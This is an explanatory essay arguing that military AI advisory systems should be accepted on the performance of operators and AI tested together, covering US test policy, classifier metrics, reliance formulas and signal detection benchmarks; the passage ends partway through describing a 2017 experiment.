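# Joint human-machine performance as the acceptance criterion for military AI

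## How military systems are accepted and what algorithm accuracy measures

Joint human-machine performance, or joint performance, is how well people do a task with a machine's help, as measured under stated conditions. Much military AI only gives advice. For example, software marks a vehicle in a drone image as hostile, and a soldier or an analyst decides what to do about it. Developers often grade such software by its algorithm accuracy, which is how often its output is right on a test set (a collection of examples with known answers) with no operator involved. Critics of this practice want joint performance to be the acceptance criterion instead, meaning the result a system must reach before officials approve it for fielding (issue to units for real use).

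In a hypothetical example, operators working alone identify vehicles correctly 80% of the time, and an AI aid alone is right 90% of the time. Those two figures are not enough to predict how accurate operators will be when they use the aid. They might reach 93% if they catch some of the AI's mistakes, or only 84% if they overrule it too often, and they could in principle fall below 80%.

### Who decides to field a system, and on what evidence

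An American weapon or sensor starts as a requirement, a written statement of what the system must do and how well. The Pentagon replaced its long-standing joint process for writing requirements in January 2026, according to the *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, its acquisition university, but the older vocabulary still appears in test documents. A threshold is the lowest value of a measure that the user will accept. An objective is the higher value the user would like, and an older Department of Defense glossary places it at the point beyond which further gains do not justify further spending. A key performance parameter is a requirement so central that missing its threshold puts the program in doubt.

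For the invented vehicle aid, a requirement might set a threshold of 85% of vehicles correctly identified and an objective of 92%, without specifying whether these figures apply to the AI alone or to an operator using it. The AI alone already meets the threshold, but nobody knows yet whether an operator using it would.

Testing traditionally has two stages, which the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), part of a study for the Department of the Air Force, describes for aircraft. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, to find faults and check it against technical specifications and the contract. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish the mission with the system in realistic conditions. A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, one that fails operational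 testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes both is cleared for fielding. A master plan sets the thresholds, objectives and decision points. The National Academies judge that this sequence worked well for about 70 years but fails for AI, because AI models need repeated retraining and therefore repeated testing.

Operators sometimes take part in developmental testing, the earlier stage. For business systems, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2020) required developmental tests in which actual operators worked through whole scenarios, partly to collect data on how people and the system interact before the operational test began.

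Operational testing measures the people as well as the equipment. Under the Department of Defense instruction that governs this stage, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the test uses typical military users, and operational effectiveness is the degree to which "the unit equipped with the system" can carry out its missions. Counting an AI aid's correct answers on stored images would not meet that definition, however many images were used.

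Under Title 10 of the United States Code, the largest weapon programs may not go beyond low-rate initial production, the small first run, until they have completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the program, must approve the test plan in writing beforehand. Afterwards the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items tested are effective and suitable for combat. The final decision on full production must wait for that report. An assessment based only on computer modeling, simulation or program documents does not count as the operational test, and the contractor's employees may take part only in jobs they would also do when the system deploys in combat.

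Under a 2017 provision of the same law, the services may tell Congress how a new system performed against comparable older equipment if the data are available without extra testing, but they don't have to. The statute therefore allows a system to pass without anyone showing that units do better with it than without it.

Many AI aids never go through the full sequence. They are software, often inexpensive, and the 2024 instruction lets testers match the operational test of a software release to how critical the capability is. For urgent purchases, which the services must be able to field in under two years, part of the assessment comes after deployment. The National Academies found that the few Air Force examples they knew of had been added to systems already in the field, outside the usual acquisition process. One of them was Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for analyzing imagery with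 AI, which is an advisory system of the kind at issue here.

Testers report their findings, but the decision belongs to a decision authority, the official who can move a program to its next stage. The Pentagon has been changing who holds this post. In November 2025 Pete Hegseth, the department's head, announced that it would reorganize its program executive offices under portfolio acquisition executives, with a direct line of authority from the program manager to the executive, as Lopez reported in *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success* (2026). The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets these executives move money and adjust a system's features. The Air Force converted its program executives to portfolio acquisition executives on 4 July 2026, in a memorandum that also delegated milestone decision authority, according to AFACPO's notice *Transition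 from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026).

The U.S. Army's *Army Signs Streamlined MRP Aligning Authority with PAEs to Accelerate Capability Delivery* describes a policy that has since given the new executives the authority to release equipment to soldiers for all Army programs. The person responsible for delivering an Army system quickly now also judges whether it is ready for release. That is a reason to set the acceptance criterion, including whose performance it measures, before the results are known.

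### How testers score a classifier

Many AI aids are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as tank or truck, target or non-target. Testers score a classifier by running it on examples that were not in its training data and comparing its answers with the known ones. Public competitions made this method routine in computer vision. In the ImageNet challenge, which ran yearly from 2010 to 2017 and covered 1,000 object categories, the organizers withheld the answers to the test images and scored entries on a server, according to the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023). AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012, had an error rate of 15.3%, more than ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2015 a network had reached 4.94%, just under the 5.1% that the National Academies give for human performance.

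Those figures are "top-5" error rates, so an entry got credit if any of its five guesses was correct. An operator who receives five guesses still has to pick one. The human in the comparison worked without the network, so the competition scored the AI and a person separately but did not measure how well a person would do using the AI.

A single error rate also hides what kind of errors the AI makes. Testers separate them with a confusion matrix, a table that sets the AI's answers against the truth. This one is for an invented detector that has judged 1,000 test images, half of them showing targets:

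| | Target present | No target present |
|---|---|---|
| AI flags it | 475 (hits) | 25 (false alarms) |
| AI does not flag it | 25 (misses) | 475 (correct rejections) |

Sensitivity is the share of real targets that the AI flags, here 475 of 500, or 95%. The false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that it flags, here 25 of 500, or 5%. Some sensor programs instead count false alarms per hour or per square kilometer. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real targets, also 475 of 500, or 95%. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here 950 of 1,000, or 95%. Precision matches sensitivity and accuracy only because this test set has as many targets as non-targets.

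With more than two categories, the matrix has an extra row and column for each additional category. The hypothetical vehicle aid would be right 90% of the time whether its errors were mixing up two models of truck or calling friendly tanks hostile.

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the AI raises an alert. Lowering the cut-off catches more targets but also causes more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. Random guessing gives an area of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. The area is useful for comparing algorithms before a cut-off has been chosen. However, an operator works with one cut-off at a time, and two algorithms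 with equal areas can differ considerably at the low false-alarm rates that matter when every alert takes time to handle.

### What changes when targets are rare

All these scores indicate performance in the field only if the test data resemble what the system will receive there. The National Academies want test data to be sound, meaning that each example is something the system could legitimately receive, and complete, meaning that the examples cover the full range of such inputs. They consider completeness much harder to achieve, because examples of rare events are difficult to collect and there are no real examples of situations that have not yet occurred.

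Even if the test images had neither flaw and the hypothetical detector kept its 95% sensitivity and 5% false-alarm rate in the field, the base rate, meaning the share of objects that are targets, could still differ. Half of the test images showed targets, but in a real search the base rate may be one in a hundred.

Among 1,000 objects, then, 10 are targets and 990 are not. The AI flags 95% of the targets, about 9.5 of them on average, and 5% of the non-targets, about 49.5. That makes 59 flags in all, and 9.5 out of 59 is a precision of about 16%. The general formula is:

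precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)]

The same detector gives these results as targets become scarcer:

| Targets per 1,000 objects | Targets flagged | Non-targets flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% | 95% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% | 95% |

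Accuracy stays at 95% as targets become rarer. The area under the ROC curve doesn't change either, because it compares targets with non-targets regardless of how many there are of each. But with 10 targets per 1,000 objects, about five in six of the alerts the operator sees are false. Raising precision to even 50% at the same sensitivity would require cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to just under 1%. Accuracy can also rank a useless system above the detector. A program that never flagged anything would classify 990 of those 1,000 objects correctly, giving it an accuracy of 99% compared with the detector's 95%.

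Precision is a better guide to the operator's workload, but it still measures only the AI's output, and the outcome depends on what the operator does with the 59 flags. If careful reviewers keep 95% of the true alerts and reject 90% of the false ones (these figures are also invented), they finish with about 9 targets and 5 false alarms. If reviewers are tired of false alerts and keep only half of the true ones, they finish with fewer than 5 targets, even though the AI found nearly all 10 and its test scores would be the same in both cases.

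An official deciding whether to field such an aid could apply either of two standards. Under an algorithm-accuracy criterion, the official approves the aid if its output, with no operator involved, reaches a stated score on a test set. Under a joint-performance criterion, the official approves it if representative operators, using it under stated conditions, reach a stated result on the task.

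## The argument for testing operator and AI together, and the objections

The case for making joint performance the acceptance criterion has four premises:

1. A decision to field a system should rest on evidence of how missions will go with it.
2. Where an operator makes the final decision, the result of the mission depends on that decision, and the algorithm's output matters only through it.
3. Nobody can work out joint performance from the separate scores of the operator and the AI.
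4. Testers can measure joint performance at a bearable cost.

If the first three claims hold, an official who knows only how accurate an advisory system's algorithm is lacks the evidence needed to decide whether to field the system. If the fourth also holds, the official can get that evidence.

A panel at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024 stressed the case for testing operator and AI together. The report of the session, *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* (Helmer, Boardman and colleagues, 2024), treats the operator as a component of the system. It compares an AI that is 95% reliable, but whose gaps the operator struggles to fill, with one that is 90% reliable and works well with its operator. The first may be less reliable in use. David Helmer, of the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, called the usual algorithm measures "inadequate" because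 they leave out what people do with the output, which can improve or spoil the result.

The panel also polled its audience, about a fifth of whom worked in testing. Most participants agreed that human-centred testing includes evaluating how effective AI systems are with human operators, but more disagreed than agreed that it includes measuring human performance with those systems. It is hard to evaluate a system's effectiveness with operators without measuring how the operators perform, and perhaps the audience took measuring human performance to mean grading soldiers.

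In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams*, Ryseff (2024), an analyst at the research institution RAND, urged the Pentagon to stop judging AI models only in isolation. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) drew on their own tests of AI tools in several safety-critical fields outside the military. Every tool had looked impressive alone, which put pressure on organizations to deploy it, but every test with people exposed significant weaknesses.

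Among AI researchers, Haupt and Brynjolfsson called in 2025 for "centaur evaluations", which *UpBench* (2025) describes as tests where people and AI systems solve tasks jointly. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*. Their main worry is that tests that pit AI against people steer developers towards replacing workers. That is a reason to build different AI, but it doesn't settle whether an official should issue a particular vehicle aid. Their practical proposals are more relevant to fielding decisions.

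### A strong claim and a moderate one

Advocates could draw a strong or a moderate conclusion from the premises. The strong one is that joint performance should replace algorithm accuracy, so nobody would need to score the AI alone. The moderate one is that joint performance should decide whether a system is fielded, but engineers should still test the AI alone to screen out weak versions beforehand and to help diagnose failures.

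The premises support only the moderate claim. They imply that algorithm accuracy is not enough to justify fielding, but it could still be useful for other purposes. Kulveit and colleagues state outright that they do not want to abandon standalone tests. They propose three tiers:

- fast, cheap tests of the AI alone, for basic screening
- tests with simulated users, while designers are still working out how people and the AI will interact
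- tests with real participants, for systems close to deployment

Advocates of testing AI by itself give the example of self-driving cars, which they say plainly need thorough testing of this kind, even though other drivers, fleet monitors and people who have to take the wheel all affect how the cars perform.

### Whether a test can show how the mission will go

A skeptic may ask why an exercise with soldiers on a range should outrank a test on stored images, since both are stand-ins for combat. The objection is partly fair. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation) acknowledges that militaries get few chances to collect data on enemy targets, and that enemies try to prevent it, so testers may have to add synthetic data.

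The same document still asks for test conditions as close as possible to deployment. It appears to be the white paper that American, Indian, European and Chinese experts completed after nearly two years of discussion, according to CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024). By its standard, the exercise is a better test of an advisory system than the stored images, because the images leave out the operator as well as the enemy.

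Commanders may also need a system immediately. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever decides to field a system weighs the test results alongside operational need, cost and schedule. A unit losing vehicles every week might reasonably take an aid that has had little testing. Urgency is a good reason to settle for less evidence, but even a short trial with a few operators gives more direct evidence about the mission than testing the AI on another batch of images.

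### Whether the operator really decides

Some weapons act with no operator in the loop. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, as the Federation of American Scientists reported, defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The second premise does not cover the individual engagements of such weapons, so neither the strong claim nor the moderate one applies to them, and testers have to judge the machine's own performance.

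People still affect the outcome, because somebody chooses where and when to activate the weapon and somebody may be able to call it off. The 2012 directive listed failures of human-machine interaction among the causes of unintended engagements. In July 2026 the Air Force and the Pentagon's advanced research agency, DARPA (2026), flew an F-16 under AI control with a human "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who watches and can step in. A joint test of that arrangement would measure whether supervisors notice trouble and intervene in time, which is a different task from identifying vehicles.

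The premise can also fail when an operator formally has the final say. Richard and colleagues imagine a command system that continuously reassigns tasks as the status of units changes. The system's rate of output determines how many recommendations each officer has to review, however small the staff, and officers have the least time to intervene when operations move fastest. Approval rates rise as the system becomes more reliable, but also as approval becomes routine. Once officers approve nearly everything, the system is in effect making the decisions.

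This is a serious objection to trusting a human check, but it makes joint tests more necessary. Only a test with operators under a realistic workload can show whether they are still making their own decisions. Richard and colleagues recommend counting the recommendations that operators reject and recording why. If operators of the invented vehicle aid accepted every answer, they would be right 90% of the time, the same as the AI alone, and the official would know that the operators were not working as a check.

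### If the AI does better alone

Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, would remove the operator altogether in some cases. At the Mitchell Institute's *Autonomy and AI Assessment with Honorable Frank Kendall* (2026), an online event on 16 July, he argued that machines don't get tired or frightened as people do. Once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, he said, "let the AI do it", according to Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026). One of his examples was a rifleman on an Army range deciding whether to shoot at pop-up targets, which he could easily imagine AI doing perfectly. He also thought many Americans would rather have their car stopped by a robot than by a police officer, because a robot can be programmed never to shoot, or to shoot only if a particular event happens.

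Kendall attached conditions, saying of the AI's superiority, "You got to be confident of that." He wanted the AI to start out better than people at their best, and he wanted the Air Force to verify that a tool does exactly what it should and to give operators plenty of practice with it. He also proposed intensive simulation, which comes close to a joint test because it could show how well operators use the tools and whether their interventions are necessary.

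His own evidence does not meet those conditions. In May 2024 he flew in an F-16 under AI control as it fought a crewed jet. Soon afterwards he called the contest roughly even and described the other pilot as "very good", with 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience (Defense One, 2024). In 2026 he said that what seems to be the same flight showed that the AI was at least as good as the best pilots at this task, but one flight cannot establish that.

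In an Air Force planning experiment, human planners took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, of which 48% were viable, and AI tools did better, according to Breaking Defense (2026). But the colonel who described the results cautioned that the organizers had deliberately made the scenario complex and unfamiliar to stretch the human participants. The experiment therefore did not compare the AI tools with people at their best. In other recent Air Force tests, experimental planning algorithms had made subtle errors.

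Even with firm proof that the AI beats the operator working alone, the decision to remove the operator depends on how well the two perform together. In the invented example, Kendall's comparison gives the AI 90% and the operator 80%. Removing the operators would lower performance by three percentage points if they reach 93% with the aid, but raise it by six if they reach only 84%. The official therefore needs both the joint result and the AI's own score, which testers would no longer collect under the strong claim.

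Kendall's argument is strongest for tasks like the one on the range, where the right answer is clear and a human check would mostly add delay. For other tasks, an official who finds that operators make the AI perform worse can also try to improve how they work together. Ryseff writes that if military human-AI teams turn out worse than the AI alone, the Pentagon would have to either let AI act without oversight or give up an advantage to less scrupulous adversaries. To avoid that choice, he proposes training operators with the AI early and building AI whose strengths differ from theirs. He writes that an AI may locate a battalion of enemy vehicles without understanding why they are there.

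For weapons, policy also limits the choice. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require an operator to approve every shot. The wording may not last, because President Trump has given the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and remove "unnecessary barriers" to fielding systems quickly, according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego.

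### What the separate scores leave out

Engineers routinely infer how an assembly will behave from tests of its parts, and they could object that the third premise rejects this practice. Richard and colleagues identify two conditions that make the inference sound. First, each part must behave in the assembly much as it did on its own, so that engineers can trace any departure to the integration. Second, engineers must know enough about how the parts interact to reason from the parts to the whole. They argue that groups of AI agents break both conditions because each agent's input is whatever another agent produces.

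An operator with an advisory AI seems to break them too. The 80% in the invented example describes people who see an image without a suggested answer, and no specification states when they will accept a suggestion. Helmer observed that many programs assume, without testing it, that a person will fix the machine's errors, and often ignore the chance that the person will overrule a correct answer. When Morey and colleagues tested nurses with an AI warning tool, misleading predictions led the nurses to misjudge cases they handled easily without it.

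A modeler could use past studies to fill in the missing figures for reliance, which is how often operators adopt the AI's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. But those figures would come from joint tests of a different system with different operators. Helmer believed in 2024 that nobody could yet model human-machine performance in a validated way.

A joint score doesn't show which part failed. Suppose operators using the invented aid reach 84% against a threshold of 85%. Engineers could not tell from that figure whether to retrain the classifier, redesign the display or give operators another week of practice. The contractor would also object to being held responsible for operators' mistakes. Morey and colleagues warn that an average can also conceal rare but severe failures. They want testers to look separately at cases where the AI does well, struggles and fails.

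Testers have to score the AI's own output to sort the cases that way, so this objection refutes the strong claim. It doesn't refute the moderate claim, because testers can record both the AI's answer and the operator's for every vehicle and see where each error began.

Component tests, however, cannot reveal faults that arise only when the components' outputs are combined. Richard and colleagues describe a planning system in which separate AI agents handle supply, the strike and intelligence collection. Each agent's plan may be sound on its own, yet the three may assume different positions for the same forces.

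### Cost, repeatability and coverage

Testing the AI alone is far cheaper, and it can cover more conditions than any group of operators could get through. In an invented example, a computer might run a detector on 100,000 stored images overnight and repeat the run the next day. Twenty operators who each judge the same 100 images produce 2,000 judgments, but if 1% of those images show snow, the test includes only one snowy image.

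Helmer and colleagues regard the mismatch in sample sizes as fundamental. Testers usually evaluate AI on massive numbers of cases, but for most systems they might get tens of human participants at best. Tests with people also tend to come late in development, when changes are hard to make.

Tests with people are also less repeatable, because people differ in skill and motivation, and a second group may produce a different result with the same software. Kulveit and colleagues answer that researchers have established ways to handle this, such as having the same people work both with and without the AI. They also suggest simulated users for early design work, but caution that current ones probably underrepresent fatigue, emotion and bias. That is a considerable drawback for military tests, since operators in the field are often tired and stressed.

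Variation can also hide the effect testers are looking for. Richard and colleagues cite an analysis of ten recent schemes for coordinating AI agents. For seven of them, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Those were tests of software, and including operators would add more variation. This problem affects the moderate claim too, because a joint test that decides whether to field a system has to be large enough to detect the difference at issue.

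Joint tests are nonetheless feasible. Morey and colleagues admit that their method is slow and expensive compared with automated tests, but they recruited about 460 people for their nursing study, far more than the tens that Helmer and colleagues expected. Nearly all were students, who are probably easier to find than trained imagery analysts. In an Air Force experiment called DASH 2, seven teams built tools to help battle management crews choose the best available weapon for a target. The final demonstrations compared human-only with human-machine performance, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*.

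Each of these tests covered one narrow task, so they make the fourth premise plausible for a single fielding decision but not for every software version in every kind of weather. A developer who followed the strong claim would have to either pay for a very large number of trials with operators or leave most conditions untested. Under the moderate claim, the AI-alone tests cover the wide range of conditions, and operators are needed only for the versions that pass those tests.

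Screening can reject the wrong system. Ryseff gives the example of an AI that looks for improvised explosive devices. It is easiest to train such an AI to find badly camouflaged devices, which soldiers would often spot anyway. A model that finds far fewer devices, but only ones that soldiers miss, would be more useful to them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that soldiers find 60 of 100 devices. One model finds 70, but 55 of those are among the soldiers' 60, so the soldiers and the model together can find at most 75. A second model finds only 30, but all are among the 40 that soldiers miss, so the soldiers and this model together can find up to 90. A minimum score of 50% on the test set would eliminate the second model before any soldier had tried it. Developers can reduce this risk by setting a low minimum and by scoring each model separately on the devices that soldiers miss.

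## Why an accurate algorithm can leave a team less accurate

As with the device-finding models, a team's result depends on which cases the AI gets right and on what operators do when they disagree with it.

### Four kinds of case

In the invented vehicle example, suppose operators have only two answers to choose from, hostile or not hostile. Each vehicle then belongs to one of four groups, depending on whether the operator would have been right without help and whether the AI is right. If their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to err on the vehicles that the operator gets wrong than on the others. Multiplication then gives the size of each group:

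| Group | Share of vehicles | Team's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72 | Right |
| Only the AI right | 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18 | Right if the operator adopts the AI's answer |
| Only the operator right | 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08 | Right if the operator rejects the AI's answer |
| Both wrong | 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02 | Wrong |

The table assumes that operators never abandon an answer when the AI agrees with it. Reliance here covers only the vehicles where the operator's own answer would have differed from the AI's. With P standing for the share of vehicles in a group, the share that the team gets right is:

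team accuracy = P(both right) + P(only AI right) × reliance when the AI is right + P(only operator right) × (1 − reliance when the AI is wrong)

Suppose operators adopt the AI's answer 60% of the time when it is right and 50% of the time when it is wrong. The team then scores 0.72 + 0.18 × 0.60 + 0.08 × 0.50 = 86.8%. Operators do better with the AI than without it (80%), which is called augmentation. But the team does worse than the AI alone (90%), so it does not achieve synergy, which requires beating the better of the two working alone.

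The missing points have two causes. Under-reliance, or rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, loses this team 40% of the 18 points in the second group, or 7.2 points. Over-reliance, or adopting the AI's answer when it is wrong, loses half of the 8 points in the third group, or 4 points. The team could not have gained the last 2 points, because the human and the AI were both wrong.

The same formula gives the 93% and 84% that the invented operators might score with the aid. Both figures assume that they adopt 40% of the AI's wrong answers. They score 93% if they also adopt 90% of its right answers, but 84% if they adopt only 40% of its right answers. Their score could even fall to 79%, below their unaided score, if they adopted 30% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. That would require the AI's mistakes to be more convincing than its correct answers.

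If engineers raise the AI's accuracy to 95% and reliance stays at 60% and 50%, the four shares become 0.76, 0.19, 0.04 and 0.01, and the team's accuracy rises to 89.4%. The AI has gained five percentage points but the team has gained only 2.6, so the team is now 5.6 points behind the AI instead of 3.2.

A more accurate AI can also make the team less accurate. For example, the operators who score 93% might get a new version that is right 92% of the time but makes more plausible mistakes. If they then adopt 90% of its wrong answers instead of 40%, their score drops to 90.8%. An update that changes where the AI errs, or how its errors look, can therefore invalidate an earlier joint result even if the algorithm's own score rises.

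### When a team beats the AI

The AI working alone gets the first two groups right. Operators improve on it only if they rescue more of its errors than they spoil of its correct answers:

P(only operator right) × (1 − reliance when the AI is wrong) > P(only AI right) × (1 − reliance when the AI is right)

In the invented example, the operators who score 86.8% correct the AI's errors on 4% of all vehicles and replace its right answers with wrong ones on 7.2%. If they still adopted half of the AI's wrong answers, they would have to adopt more than about 78% of its right ones to beat it. With the 95% accurate version, that threshold rises to about 89%, because a better AI leaves operators fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

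Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient for synergy when the AI is more accurate than the person and the team keeps every answer on which the two agree. They also cover the case where people sometimes change an agreed answer. The gain from resolving disagreements must then outweigh any net loss from those changes, and this must hold whether the team is compared with the person alone or with the AI alone. Both results follow from subtracting one total from another, so they don't depend on assumptions about how people think.

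Campagner and colleagues applied their conditions to seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians recorded their own diagnosis, saw the output of a real or simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. The last two columns of this table, calculated from the published counts, show how often clinicians adopted the AI's answer when either their initial diagnosis or the AI's answer was right, but not both.

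| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Reliance when only the AI was right | Reliance when only the clinician was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 9% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 14% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 15% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 22% |
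| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 36% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 10% |

Synergy appeared only in the last three studies, where the clinicians were slightly better than the AI to begin with. Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. But in those four studies, clinicians who had been right themselves rejected about 85% or more of the AI's wrong answers, so they were still correcting it. The problem seems to have been under-reliance, because clinicians who had been wrong also rejected most of the AI's right answers. Committing to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's may have made them reluctant to change it.

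Many researchers aim for appropriate reliance. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it as following the AI when it is right and you are wrong, and ignoring it when it is wrong and you are right. Campagner and colleagues turn this into a measurable standard by asking whether people do each more often than not.

Meeting that standard of appropriate reliance does not guarantee synergy. If the invented operators adopted 60% of the AI's right answers and rejected 60% of its wrong ones, they would meet it but score only 87.6%, less than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues state that appropriate reliance does guarantee synergy under any of eight sets of extra conditions. These operators would satisfy one of those sets, so that part of the theorem cannot be correct as stated.

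Synergy is also a relative measure, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. If operators are right 55% of the time and an AI is right 60% of the time, a team that is right 62% of the time has achieved synergy, but it would still be useless for identifying hostile vehicles.

### When both make the same mistakes

So far the invented operator and AI have made independent errors. That is optimistic, since both may be looking at the same blurred image. Error correlation measures how far their mistakes fall on the same cases, with 0 meaning independence. Writing e for each partner's error rate and ρ for the correlation, the share of cases that both get wrong is:

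P(both wrong) = e(operator) × e(AI) + ρ × √[e(operator) × (1 − e(operator)) × e(AI) × (1 − e(AI))]

For the hypothetical vehicle aid, the probability that both are wrong is 0.02 + 0.12ρ. At a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 8% of vehicles and the operator alone is right on only 2%. With reliance at the original 60% and 50%, the team's score falls only from 86.8% to 86.2%. But beating the AI becomes much harder, because operators must adopt about 92% of its right answers instead of 78%. At two-thirds, the highest correlation possible with these two accuracies, the AI errs only where the operator also errs, so choosing between their answers can't improve on the AI's accuracy.

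*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) proposes a general threshold above which synergy is impossible, partly to explain why a meta-analysis found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better partner alone. The threshold covers any rule that combines the two answers using each partner's confidence. Such a threshold would be useful in deciding whether a joint system is worth developing.

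However, their formula is exact only when both partners are close to guessing, as they acknowledge in a footnote. For two partners of equal accuracy a, it sets the threshold for their error correlation at a² ÷ (1 − a). This threshold is 0.5 when both are guessing but 3.2 when both are 80% accurate, although a correlation can't exceed 1. The formula therefore doesn't support their example, in which partners at 80% need an error correlation below 0.8. For the invented vehicle aid, it gives a threshold of 3.1, although a correlation of two-thirds already rules out any gain. Testers would do better to count the four groups directly.

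### The best an operator could do

If the hypothetical operators always knew which of the two answers was right, they would get every case right except those in the last group and score 98%. Real operators don't always know, so a fair benchmark has to allow for their uncertainty. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise, provides such a benchmark.

The theory assumes that each image gives an observer some amount of evidence that the vehicle is hostile. Hostile vehicles produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies randomly and the two ranges overlap. The observer answers "hostile" whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity in this theory, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations of the noise. (It is not the same quantity as a classifier's sensitivity.) Testers can calculate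 it from an observer's results:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into the matching point on the standard normal curve. A d′ of 0 means the observer is guessing. If half the vehicles are hostile and the observer favors neither answer, d′ is twice the z of the proportion correct. The hypothetical operator, who is 80% accurate, has a d′ of 1.683, and the AI, which is 90% accurate, has a d′ of 2.563.

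Suppose now that the two have independent noise and that someone combines their evidence in the best possible way, giving each a weight in proportion to its d′. The result is the square root of the sum of squares:

d′(team) = √[d′(operator)² + d′(AI)²] = √(1.683² + 2.563²) ≈ 3.07

Converted back, that is 93.7% correct, less than four points above the AI alone. If the noise is correlated, with a correlation of r between the two partners' evidence, the formula becomes:

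d′(team) = √[(d′(operator)² + d′(AI)² − 2r × d′(operator) × d′(AI)) ÷ (1 − r²)]

With r at 0.3 the best possible score falls to 91.4%. The gain disappears completely when r reaches about 0.66, the ratio of the smaller d′ to the larger. (This r describes the underlying evidence, so it is not the same number as the error correlation.)

An AI that shows only its answer withholds the strength of its evidence, which the operator could have used. The operator then does best by using two cut-offs, a low one after the AI says "hostile" and a high one after it says "not hostile". With the formula in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, the invented operator could reach at most 91.8% this way, compared with 93.7% from graded evidence. Under this model, the 93% that the invented operators might achieve would therefore require more than a yes or no from the AI.

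The ideal operator with a yes-or-no aid adopts about 92% of the AI's right answers and about 60% of its wrong ones. That is a lot of over-reliance, but the operator cannot be sure which answers are wrong. Resisting more of the errors would also mean rejecting more correct answers, which are far more common. Judging operators only by how many of the AI's errors they accept would therefore penalize the best strategy.

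Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, approximate the combined d′ of a person and a yes-or-no aid by subtracting 0.3 × d′(operator) × d′(AI) from the sum of the two squared d′ values, then taking the square root. They found that the two partners gain most when they are about equally good. A person and an aid that each have a d′ of 1 can reach about 1.3 together. If the aid's d′ is 2, the same person can raise it only to about 2.06, and a small misjudgment about how far to trust the aid can make the pair worse than the aid alone.

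They think their calculation probably overstates the benefit because it assumes independent evidence. It also assumes that people look just as carefully when they have an aid. In one early experiment they describe, people listening for a sound seemed to pay less attention to it when a very reliable visual cue was available, although the sound was the better guide. If operators with a vehicle aid looked less carefully, their own judgment would no longer be right 80% of the time, and the four groups would have to be recounted.

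Research on this kind of teamwork began with alarms. Irwin Pollack and A. B. Madans analyzed combinations of detectors in 1964, and Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modeled operators supported by automatic warnings in cockpits, factories and power plants. Designers usually set an alarm's cut-off to give the best balance of hits and false alarms for the alarm alone, but Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best result for the alarm and the operator together. A developer who tunes a classifier for its own test score may therefore choose the wrong cut-off for the people who will use it.

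### How far people fall short

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, measured how close people come to these ideals. In three experiments, 108 participants judged, with and without an aid, whether images made of blue and orange dots were mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was only about 52 to 48. The researchers truthfully told participants that the aid was right 93% of the time.

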